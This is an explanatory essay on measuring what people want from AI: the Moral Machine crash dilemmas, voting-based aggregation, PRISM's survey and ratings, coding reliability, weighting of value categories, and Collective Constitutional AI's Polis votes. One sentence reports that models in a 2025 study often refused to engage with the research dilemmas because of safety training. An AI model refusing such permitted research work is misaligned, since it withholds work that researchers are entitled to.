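One decision says little about a person's reasons. Someone who saves a boy in the car may care about his age, or may want to punish the pedestrians for crossing on red. Awad and colleagues separated such reasons with conjoint analysis, which varies several attributes at random and compares the choices that follow. Their measure is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). For age, it is

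AMCE = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly)

with both probabilities averaged over all combinations of the other attributes.

Suppose users judge 200 dilemmas, each between a young group and an elderly group that differ only in age and in which one survives if the car stays on course.

| Dilemmas | Users spare the young | Users spare the elderly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in which staying on course spares the young | 80 | 20 |
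| 100 in which swerving spares the young | 70 | 30 |

Users spare the young in 150 of the 200 dilemmas, or 75%, and the elderly in 25%, so the effect of age is 0.50. They keep the car on course in 110 dilemmas, or 55%, sparing the young in 80 of these and the elderly in 30. They make it swerve in the other 45%, so the effect of inaction is 0.10. If staying on course had always spared the young, the preference for inaction would have inflated the age effect to 0.60. Random variation prevents this because inaction then spares each group equally often.

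The real figures are close to those in the example. Awad and colleagues found an effect of 0.49 for age and 0.06 for inaction. Every dilemma about age set younger characters against older ones, so an effect of 0.49 means that users spared the younger group about three times in four. An effect of 0.06 means that they chose inaction in only 53% of cases.

Such an average does not show how people divide. An effect of 0.49 could arise because everyone spares the young three times in four, or because three quarters of people always do and the rest never do. The size of an effect also depends on which dilemmas the researchers include. They later added a few with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but kept them out of the main results. They estimated that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and increase those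 of legality, inaction and being a pedestrian. The age effect would fall to about 0.25 even though people's views had not changed.

### The strongest preferences and the three clusters

Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Their preferences for sparing women and fit people were weaker, and their preferences for sparing pedestrians and for inaction were the weakest. In a separate analysis of single characters, users spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult man or woman, and they spared a criminal less often than a dog.

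Personal background made little difference to users' preferences. Among the 492,921 users whose demographic answers the researchers analyzed, no preference changed direction with age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. For instance, men and women both favored sparing women, though women did so more strongly.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, then grouped countries with similar profiles. Three clusters emerged:

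- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preferences for the young and for people of high status are much weaker than elsewhere.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It favors the young, women, the fit and people of high status more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly.

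These comparisons use standardized scores, which show where a country stands relative to the others, so a country with a low score for sparing the young can still prefer to spare them over the elderly. Suppose the average age effect across countries were 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.07. A country with an effect of 0.40 would score −1, although its people would still spare the young in 70% of dilemmas.

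Scores are also uncertain for countries with few respondents. If 101 people each complete one session, they judge 202 dilemmas about age, and the estimated effect of age has a margin of error of at least 0.12. The broad pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance. Across 72 countries, those culturally further from the United States, as measured from the World Values Survey, also tended to differ more from it in their Moral Machine preferences (a correlation of 0.49). People in more unequal countries also drew sharper distinctions between characters of high and low status.

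### A voting system built from the answers

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the website's data to automate decisions. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, about 14 per person. Their system fits a model of each voter, combines all the models into one, and uses it to choose an outcome in a new dilemma.

They describe each outcome by a list x of 23 numbers, such as how many of its characters are elderly women and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter has a matching list of weights, β, and the product β · x is the score that the voter gives the outcome. The probability that the voter prefers x to another outcome z is

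P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 84%. For each voter, the system looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

The system then averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters. When a car faces a dilemma, the system scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score, which takes a fraction of a second. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for cases where every technical way of avoiding harm has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

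They prove that this final step matches a vote. In the combined model, if outcome a has a higher score than outcome b, any ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. If a voting rule treats all voters and all outcomes alike and never penalizes an outcome for rising in someone's ranking, it must therefore count the top-scoring outcome among its winners. Most familiar rules meet these conditions. Voting cycles, in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, cannot occur in the combined model. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) shows that the same outcome wins if "better" means that a majority prefers it, but leaves open how to stop voters from manipulating the result.

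The proof applies to the combined model, and averaging the voters' models can change which alternative wins. Suppose two voters score x one point above z, and a third scores z three points above x. The third voter's extreme weights outweigh the moderate weights of the other two, so the average favors z by one third of a point and the system picks z. But the individual models put the probability of each voter choosing x at 84%, 84% and 0.1%, so x would win the expected vote with 56%.

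To find out how often this happens, Noothigattu and colleagues created 3,000 test dilemmas. For each one, they drew voters at random, generated rankings from those voters' individual models, and found the winner by Borda count, a rule that gives an outcome more points the higher people rank it. The combined model picked the same winner in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten.

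"Predicting the collective choice" here means predicting which outcome the fitted models of the voters would elect. The 1.3 million people did not vote on the test dilemmas themselves, so the percentages show that averaging loses little information, but they don't measure whether the individual models are right.

Those models are open to doubt because each has 23 weights to estimate from about 14 answers. Noothigattu and colleagues tested this step on 20 invented voters whose true weights they knew. With ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models elected the correct winner out of five in 84.3% of cases. With 20 features, the figure fell to 74.6%. Errors partly cancel with more voters, and doubling the number to 40 raised the ten-feature figure to 89.3%. More answers per person also help. In a related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, many participants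 made as many as 100 comparisons, and their models predicted individual choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

The system could probably be tested more directly by comparing its choices with those of an actual majority of users. The website's design allows only 8,298 distinct dilemmas about age, which should account for two of every 13 choices. Each dilemma would then have about 340 real votes on average, enough for this comparison. Noothigattu and colleagues do not report one.

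### Who took part

Anyone could use the website, so its users are not a probability sample of any country. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American users to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The order of the effects stayed the same except for the weak preference for pedestrians. This is reassuring about those four characteristics, but users may differ from the public in other ways that the reweighting did not correct.

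Awad and colleagues accept that their results do not settle what societies want. They argue that the experiment's users resemble the internet-connected people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early. That makes the users a reasonable sample for a car maker studying its first customers, but a regulator also has to consider pedestrians who will never buy such a car.

### The missing option of equal treatment

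Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, identified a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. Every Moral Machine dilemma makes users choose which group to sacrifice, and none lets them ask the car to treat both groups equally. Bigman and Gray surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about how self-driving cars should behave. For example, among respondents who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose to save women. Among those who could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did so.

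In a further survey, 89.9% preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to one that also considers personal features such as age and gender.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, answered that the wording had favored equality. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

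The reply also included unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After making their 13 decisions, users could move a slider to state how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The three methods give similar results for some attributes and conflicting results for others.

| Attribute | Crash dilemmas | Bigman and Gray's questions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
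| Number of lives | Strongly favor more | Most favor more | Favor more |
| Age | Strongly favor the young | About 80% for equality | Favor the young |
| Legality | Favor legal crossers | Equality most popular at first; 53.1% for legal crossers after rewording | Favor legal crossers |
| Social status | Favor high status | 84.7% for ignoring it, after rewording | Equality most popular |
| Gender | Weakly favor women | 97.9% for equality | Equality most popular |
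| Fitness | Weakly favor the fit | 88.8% for ignoring it, after rewording | Equality most popular |

The sliders are not entirely independent evidence, because each one started near the position implied by the user's forced choices. Awad and colleagues therefore also looked at only the people who had moved the slider in question, and found the same pattern. However, these people were still volunteers who had just completed a session of dilemmas about who should die.

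For gender, fitness and status, the evidence favors Bigman and Gray, since equality was the most popular answer whenever people could give it. The question of age remains unsettled. Awad and colleagues are right that people who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices, and an effect of 0.49 shows that many did not. But a person can favor a child when forced to choose and still object to a car programmed to do so. A system trained only on the dilemmas would learn the preference but not whether people object to programming it into cars.

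### Germany's rules and the use of crash dilemmas

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister, addressed these cases before Awad and colleagues published their results. The commission's members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car industry executives. Rule 7 of the report's 20 rules puts human life above animals and property, as the Moral Machine's users did. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

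The prohibition conflicts with the users' strong preference for saving the young. Awad and colleagues argue that governments which give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child, but they don't conclude that the rule is wrong. The size of the backlash depends on how strongly people want cars to favor the young. This is unsettled, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose the equal treatment that the rule requires.

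The commission also argued in Rule 8 that a decision between one human life and another depends on the specific situation, including unpredictable behavior by the people involved, so no one can program it in advance in a way that is ethically beyond question. It wanted engineers to prevent such dilemmas through better sensors, brakes and defensive driving.

A related objection is that the dilemmas are too artificial to guide policy. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes the starkest version as rare, and likely to become rarer if self-driving cars are safer overall. Awad and colleagues reply that society needs to agree on a rule beforehand even if it rarely applies, and that cars will more often have to divide risks between road users. The second argument is stronger, but the dilemmas don't measure that kind of choice. Users knew for certain who each character was and who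 would die. A car passing between a cyclist and an oncoming van has to decide how much room to leave each of them, which shifts a small probability of injury from one person to another. People may well judge that differently from a choice between certain deaths. Awad and colleagues add that preferences could change once self-driving cars have killed real, identifiable people.

### Comparing language models with the human choices

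Researchers now use the human effects as a benchmark for language models. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave up to 10,000 dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations, calculated the same nine effects from their answers, and measured the Euclidean distance D between each model's effects and the human ones.

Larger models were closer to the human figures. The distance was roughly proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained only half of the variation, and Takemoto had to rely on published estimates of size for commercial models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Release date made no detectable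 difference after accounting for size.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares specially trained models with the Moral Machine's users. In its first tests, models often refused to engage with the dilemmas because of their safety training. Forced-choice data cannot record a refusal, just as they could not record that a person wanted equal treatment.

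Takemoto describes a smaller distance as better alignment with human moral preferences. The distance measures how closely a model matches the average forced choices of the website's volunteers, including a preference for people of high status that the volunteers rejected on the sliders. A model that followed the German commission's rule and ignored age would have an age effect of zero, so its distance would be 0.49 even if it matched the volunteers perfectly on the other eight attributes.

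## PRISM and the sorting of stated wishes

The Moral Machine's users could only choose between the outcomes on the screen. Participants in PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, could also say in their own words how an AI system should behave. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were born in 75 countries. They include about 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, in samples that roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers recruited the others through 33 separate country studies, because Europeans and North Americans would otherwise have dominated. Even so, white, Western and educated people are overrepresented.

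Each participant first completed a survey, writing a few sentences of instructions to an AI and using sliders to rate the importance of eight qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity. Most then held six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the model that scored highest. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies, each linked to the participant's profile.

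### How the choice of raters changes the result

These links let Kirk and colleagues test what happens when different people do the rating. In their simulation, a small panel picks the model it rates highest on average, and everyone else has to use that model. They drew many random panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the US sample, as well as panels of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over. They then measured how well each panel's choice suited the whole sample and the groups within it.

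Smaller panels more often picked a model that suited the population poorly, and panels of men tended to pick worse models for everyone else. Panels of 100 white participants did better on average across the population than representative panels of the same size, so a developer who looked only at that average would have preferred the all-white panels, even though they did worse for participants who were not white.

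No panel could have satisfied everyone, because even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite among the roughly four replies shown.

The ranking of the 21 models also depended on who rated them. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, and llama-7b fell seven places among those in Asia. Some of this movement may be noise, because the top ten models scored almost the same in random samples of 100 people. The subjects people raised may also explain some of it. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, and participants in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. But people's tastes differed even when the subject was the same. Seven religious and seven nonreligious people all asked whether God exists, and they disagreed about which replies were good.

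### What people mean by truthfulness

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied the instructions participants wrote before they talked to any model. They sorted the 1,500 answers into about 50 categories, adapted from a list based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. One researcher read every answer and marked whether the person requested each value, rejected it or had mixed feelings about it. The table shows the five most requested values and three that many people rejected.

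| Category | Request it | Mixed or unclear | Reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 (49%) | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, friendship and love | 348 (23%) | 8 | 6 |
| Utility | 334 (22%) | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 (22%) | 4 | 4 |
| Keeping people free from danger | 319 (21%) | 10 | 0 |
| Human likeness | 131 (9%) | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on what the AI will say | 106 (7%) | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users | 12 (1%) | 5 | 265 |

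These percentages show what came to mind while people wrote two to five sentences, and many more would presumably say they wanted truthfulness if asked. On the same survey's sliders, participants gave factual accuracy an average importance of 89 out of 100 and creativity 70, though only 9% mentioned creativity in writing (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*). The wording of an open question also affects the answers. PRISM's instructions suggested that an AI might behave differently in professional work and in storytelling, and many requests for customization draw the same distinction.

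Most people who asked for truthfulness used words like "factual" or "accurate" without explaining them. Those who did explain meant different things. Some wanted the AI to present all sides so they could decide for themselves. Others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group referred to science, peer review or fact-checking. A few wanted knowledge that is unpopular or that "political correctness" might suppress. Many also asked the AI to admit when it is unsure.

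A model can satisfy some of these wishes together, such as citing its sources and admitting uncertainty, but others conflict. A reply that reports the medical consensus on whether a vaccine is safe satisfies someone who trusts experts but disappoints someone who wants every worldview to have equal weight. One PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

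In 1956 the philosopher Walter Bryce Gallie introduced the term *essentially contested concept* for words like "art" and "social justice". People agree that such a word names something valuable but keep disagreeing, for serious reasons, about what deserves the name. Two people who use "bank" in different senses can clear up the confusion by saying which one they mean. But people who disagree about social justice each think their own use is the right one, so stating their definitions doesn't end the dispute.

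Some of the disagreement about truthfulness is the kind Gallie had in mind, such as whether an expert consensus should outrank an unpopular view. The difference between asking for sources and asking for accuracy is mostly one of emphasis. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many people held each meaning, so it is unclear how much real conflict there is within the 49%. People who give the same answer may not mean the same thing by it, which survey researchers would recognize as a failure of measurement invariance.

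### One answer under three sets of categories

The choice of categories can also change the result. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory as self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed to explain moral judgements, originally had five categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

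Suppose a participant writes: "Be honest. Treat everyone equally. Protect children from danger, be kind to people in distress, and let me make up my own mind." A coder could plausibly sort the five wishes as follows.

| Wish | Schwartz's basic values | Moral foundations | Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | Benevolence | None | Honesty |
| Treat everyone equally | Universalism | Fairness | Equality and social justice |
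| Protect children from danger | Security | Care | Keeping people free from danger |
| Be kind to people in distress | Benevolence | Care | Helpfulness, friendship and love |
| Let me make up my own mind | Self-direction | None | Influencing users (rejected) |

Under Schwartz's values, 40% of the wishes fall under benevolence and 20% each under universalism, security and self-direction. Under the moral foundations, two wishes have no category. If the coder drops them, 67% of the remaining wishes fall under care and 33% under fairness. Haidt and his colleagues later proposed liberty as a sixth foundation, and adding it would reduce care to 50%. The third list spreads the wishes evenly over five categories. Depending on the list, the participant could therefore appear to care mostly about preventing suffering or to have no main priority.

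Neither theory was meant to cover what people want from software. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale applied their adapted list, they found no requests for inner harmony, self-respect or a sense of belonging. The list also had no separate category for specific requests about style, such as a preference for short answers.

### How well coders agree

Two people who use the same list can still sort an answer differently. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale measured the agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

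κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average kappa over the categories was 0.49.

This agreement is weaker than it may sound. Suppose each coder finds a request for politeness in 22% of answers. They would agree on about 66% of answers by chance (0.22² + 0.78²), and a kappa of 0.49 means that they agree on about 82%. Most of that agreement is on answers that neither coder marked. When one coder finds a request for politeness, the other finds it only about 60% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points between two categories could therefore depend on who did the coding.

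A language model that coded the same sample agreed slightly better with the human coder, at 0.55. That coder had seen the model's results before her final pass, though, and thought they had made her more alert to requests for obedience. Much of the disagreement between the two people came from a few categories, such as customization, which each interpreted consistently but differently from the other. They could probably have agreed more often if they had discussed these categories first.

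*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) took this approach to audit three datasets that developers use to train language models. The researchers drew up seven categories of values from work in philosophy and related fields, and five of them practiced together before coding. Their agreement on 200 test items was 0.85 by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. They then labeled 6,501 items from an Anthropic dataset and trained a classifier to label the rest. Information seeking and wisdom or knowledge were the most common values in all three datasets, while well-being, justice and rights were among the rarest.

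The high agreement shows that trained coders can apply the seven categories consistently, but not that the labels capture what the raters valued. In the Anthropic data, Obi and colleagues labeled both the replies that raters chose and those they rejected. If someone asks for a recipe and gets two answers, both might count as information seeking, whatever made the rater prefer one. The audit is therefore better evidence about the subjects of the conversations than about the values that training rewards. Comparing the labels of chosen and rejected replies would give stronger evidence about those values.

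### Answers without a settled opinion

Sorting answers is useful only if they reflect actual opinions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers are *non-attitudes*, given by people who have no settled opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In his data, Americans answered the same political questions several times over four years. On some issues, their answers were so weakly correlated from one time to the next that many people seemed to be choosing at random.

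Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI training data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They found 683 pairs in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly the same exchange twice, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They then classified 44 such cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical, and attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. One person greeted a model with "Hello" three times and rated the same friendly reply 10, 50 and 100.

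All 44 cases were already inconsistent, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are across PRISM's ratings. There is also a simpler explanation for some of them. Participants rated opening replies side by side on a slider without numbers, so an ordinary greeting might have looked dull next to a livelier one and excellent next to an error message.

Converse's critics made a similar argument. Christopher Achen proposed in 1975 that most people do have stable opinions, but that vague questions measure them badly. In this view, an answer is the person's true position plus a random error, and the correlation between two interviews is

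r = Var(true position) / (Var(true position) + Var(error))

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a correlation of 0.64 between people's two answers about the impact of AI. This correlation fits this model if nobody's opinion changed and error made up 36% of the variance. It fits Converse's theory equally well if 64% of people gave the same answer twice and 36% answered at random both times. To tell the two apart, researchers need either more interviews with the same people, to see whether everybody's answers vary a little or some people's vary a lot, or several questions on the same issue, so that the errors average out.

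Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder used the second method in 2008 and found that averaging answers to many questions made people's measured positions on broad issues much more stable. This is good evidence that measurement error explains much of the instability. It gives less reason to trust responses to single items, which are what AI developers usually collect. Someone may have a firm position on economic policy but no settled view on whether a chatbot answered a question about Kanye West well.

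Achen also found that education and political interest barely predicted whose answers were unstable, and therefore attributed the instability to the questions. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in raters' consistency in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. But they doubt that the errors cancel out, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13 points lower. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

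However, removing these people could introduce another bias. A rater who scores almost every prompt near 100 will look very consistent because the scores have little room to vary, while a moderate rater's scores can vary in both directions. This limit of the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

A genuine opinion should also last and predict what the person does. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants almost two years later and showed them the instructions they had written. Although most now used AI much more often, 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. This is a fairly easy test of whether an opinion lasts, because people may be reluctant to disown their own words.

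The evidence on whether people's behavior matches their stated wishes is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that participants who gave a quality high priority tended to favor models that other people considered strong in it, but not replies that scored higher on a text-based measure of it. Concrete requests were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less weight to length in their ratings. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations and found 12 replies with factual claims, nine of which contained errors. In two cases, the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. People who want the truth may still reward false replies because they can't recognize the errors.

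### Grouping people by background or by judgement

In PRISM's written answers, gender and education are poor guides to what a person wants. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for helpfulness and friendship, and people with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, but differences of this size leave a lot of overlap between groups.

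*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) groups people by their judgements instead. A language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a *value profile*, a short description of the values that might explain them, such as "high tolerance for offensive language". A second model uses the profile to predict the person's other ratings.

They measure how much a profile helps by how far it lowers the second model's average loss. The loss on each answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If a profile raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51. On four large datasets, the best profiles gave the second model more than 70% of the improvement it got from reading the past ratings directly. Demographic details helped very little, except in OpinionQA, whose political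 questions are easier to predict from party and ideology.

Next, Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into clusters, each with one shared profile. Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in a dataset of toxicity ratings and 51% in OpinionQA. With eight clusters, the predictions were about as good as with a separate profile for each person. The OpinionQA clusters largely reproduced the division between liberals and conservatives, although the models had seen no demographic data. Clusters of toxicity raters cut across all the demographic groups, so a comparison by age or gender would have missed the main disagreement. Clusters worked less well for hate speech, where people differ in more ways.

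Profiles have a built-in advantage in this comparison because they come from earlier ratings on the same task. They are also guesses, since different values can lead to the same ratings. They did not work equally well everywhere, and the PRISM results were too noisy to conclude much from because the experiment had only about 8,000 choices. Chen and colleagues were similarly limited, with about six conversations per person. Personal information improved their predictions of participants' choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared tastes improved them by 1.11.

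Demographic groups still have one important use, which is weighting a sample to match the census. No census counts people with a high tolerance for offensive language, so researchers have to estimate their share from the sample itself. That estimate may be wrong if the sample consists of paid online workers. Estimated shares of opinion groups computed from votes have the same problem.

### Splitting one category in two

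Once the categories are chosen, someone has to decide how much each should count. Equal weights favor values that are split into more categories. If Schwartz's ten values count equally, benevolence has a weight of 10%. If a researcher then splits it into honesty and kindness, there are 11 categories, and those two together have a weight of 2/11, or about 18%. Each other value falls from 10% to about 9%, although nobody has changed their mind. In general, splitting one of k equal categories in two raises its total weight from 1/k to 2/(k + 1), which is nearly double if k is large.

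This can easily happen by accident. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to break PRISM's written answers into separate principles. In one example, the wish for AI to be "honest and accurate" becomes two principles, one about providing accurate information and another about avoiding fabrication and admitting uncertainty. In another, a wish for AI to stay respectful and avoid hateful or offensive language remains a single principle. If one person expressed both wishes and each principle counted equally, truthfulness would have two thirds of the weight and respect one third.

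The list of 31 values in *VISPA* poses a similar risk. Zheng and colleagues select the six values most relevant to a question and generate a separate response for each. Their list has separate entries for toxicity and harmfulness, and for fairness and justice, so closely related values could take up several of the six places.

Equal weights also don't account for how many people hold a value. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data, 729 people requested truthfulness and one person requested honoring elders, but equal weights would count both values the same.

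Weighting by population share solves the problem for groups of people, provided that everyone belongs to exactly one group. Wu and Bodhwani give the formula for combining them:

P(y) = Σ w_g P(y | g)

Here w_g is group g's share of the population and P(y | g) is the share of its members who give answer y. Suppose a group makes up 40% of the population and 60% of its members support a proposal. The group contributes 24 percentage points to the total. Now suppose a researcher splits the group into one part with 30% of the population and 70% support, and another with 10% of the population and 30% support. The parts contribute 21 and 3 points, which still add up to 24.

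Wishes are harder to weight because most people have several. A developer could give each person one vote to divide among their wishes, so people who write long answers wouldn't have more influence. But the person whose wish for honesty became two principles would still give truthfulness two thirds of that vote.

Counting the people who mention each value creates the opposite problem, since splitting a popular value makes each part look less popular. If Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had divided truthfulness by meaning, the largest group would have been the people who just asked for facts or accuracy. They are a majority of the 729, or at least 365 people. That group could have been only slightly larger than the 348 people who asked for helpfulness, friendship and love, and truthfulness would then have lost its clear lead.

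Asking people to set the weights themselves doesn't fully solve the problem either. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that people gave an attribute more total weight when they saw it broken into parts. Developers can at least recalculate their results after merging similar categories, and treat a conclusion as doubtful if it changes.

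## Public votes on rules for a chatbot

PRISM's participants wrote down their wishes separately, and researchers grouped those wishes afterwards. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, members of the public voted on each other's wishes, and Anthropic trained a language model on the most widely accepted ones. Anthropic already had a training method, Constitutional AI, that makes a model follow a written list of principles, but its own staff had compiled the list. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the project, acknowledges that this gives developers an outsized role in choosing a model's values.

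*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes its participants as 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region. Only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part. Without this filter, pilot participants had submitted more spam and off-topic remarks. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never discussed it with anyone, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans.

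Participants saw one proposed rule at a time and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes, they could add rules of their own. The team supplied the first 21 rules, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person, although the published average is 34.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant or technically impossible, and rewording some of the others. For example, it dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. About a quarter of the statements remained, 275 in total.

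### How Polis sorts voters into groups

Participants voted using a modified version of Polis, an open-source program that governments and political movements also use for consultations. Taiwan's government used it when deciding how to regulate Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the program turns votes into a map of opinion.

Polis starts with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each statement. An "agree" counts as 1, a "disagree" as −1 and a "pass" as 0. Most cells are blank because most people vote on only some of the statements. In the Anthropic experiment, with 38 votes per person and 275 statements, at least 86% of the table would have been blank. Polis fills each blank with the average of the votes that the statement received. If eight people agree and two disagree, everyone who didn't vote on the statement gets 0.6. Polis leaves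 out people who cast fewer than seven votes.

Next, Polis reduces the table to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. Each person becomes a point on a map, and people who vote alike are close together. People who cast few votes land near the center because their rows consist mostly of averages. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the center by √(C/C_p), where C is the number of statements and C_p is the number the person voted on. For example, someone who voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far from the center.

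Polis then sorts people into groups with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm assigns each person to the nearest of several group centers, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups, and selects the number that puts people closest to their own group compared with the other groups. In the Anthropic experiment, it selected two.

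Finally, Polis uses the groups to score each statement. The *group-aware consensus* of a statement s is the product, over all groups g, of the estimated chance that a member agrees:

GAC(s) = Π (A_g + 1) / (V_g + 2)

A_g is the number of members who agreed, and V_g is the number who voted, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted, and their effect shrinks as more members vote.

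Suppose there is a group of 800 people and a group of 200, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Support among the 800 | Support among the 200 | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 721/802 × 41/202 ≈ 0.18 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 561/802 × 141/202 ≈ 0.49 |

Statement A would win a simple vote, but statement B has a much higher consensus score. The formula gives both groups the same influence regardless of size, so one member of the smaller group counts as much as four members of the larger one.

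### From votes to a trained model

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by this score and kept the top-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723. With two groups, 85% support in each gives a statement about that score.

The team merged overlapping statements to avoid the category-splitting problem, but this also discarded evidence of what mattered to people. Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. The team then rephrased each rule as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution has 75 principles.

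About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appear in the staff-written one. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it encourages good behavior more often than it forbids bad behavior. It has no close match for the staff's principles about avoiding the impression of medical expertise and being unobjectionable to children.

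To train a model on a constitution, developers have it write two replies to each of many prompts. A grader model picks the reply in each pair that better fits a principle, and developers train the reward model on these choices instead of human ratings. Huang and colleagues trained one small model on the public constitution and another on the staff's, keeping everything else the same, including the prompts and random seeds.

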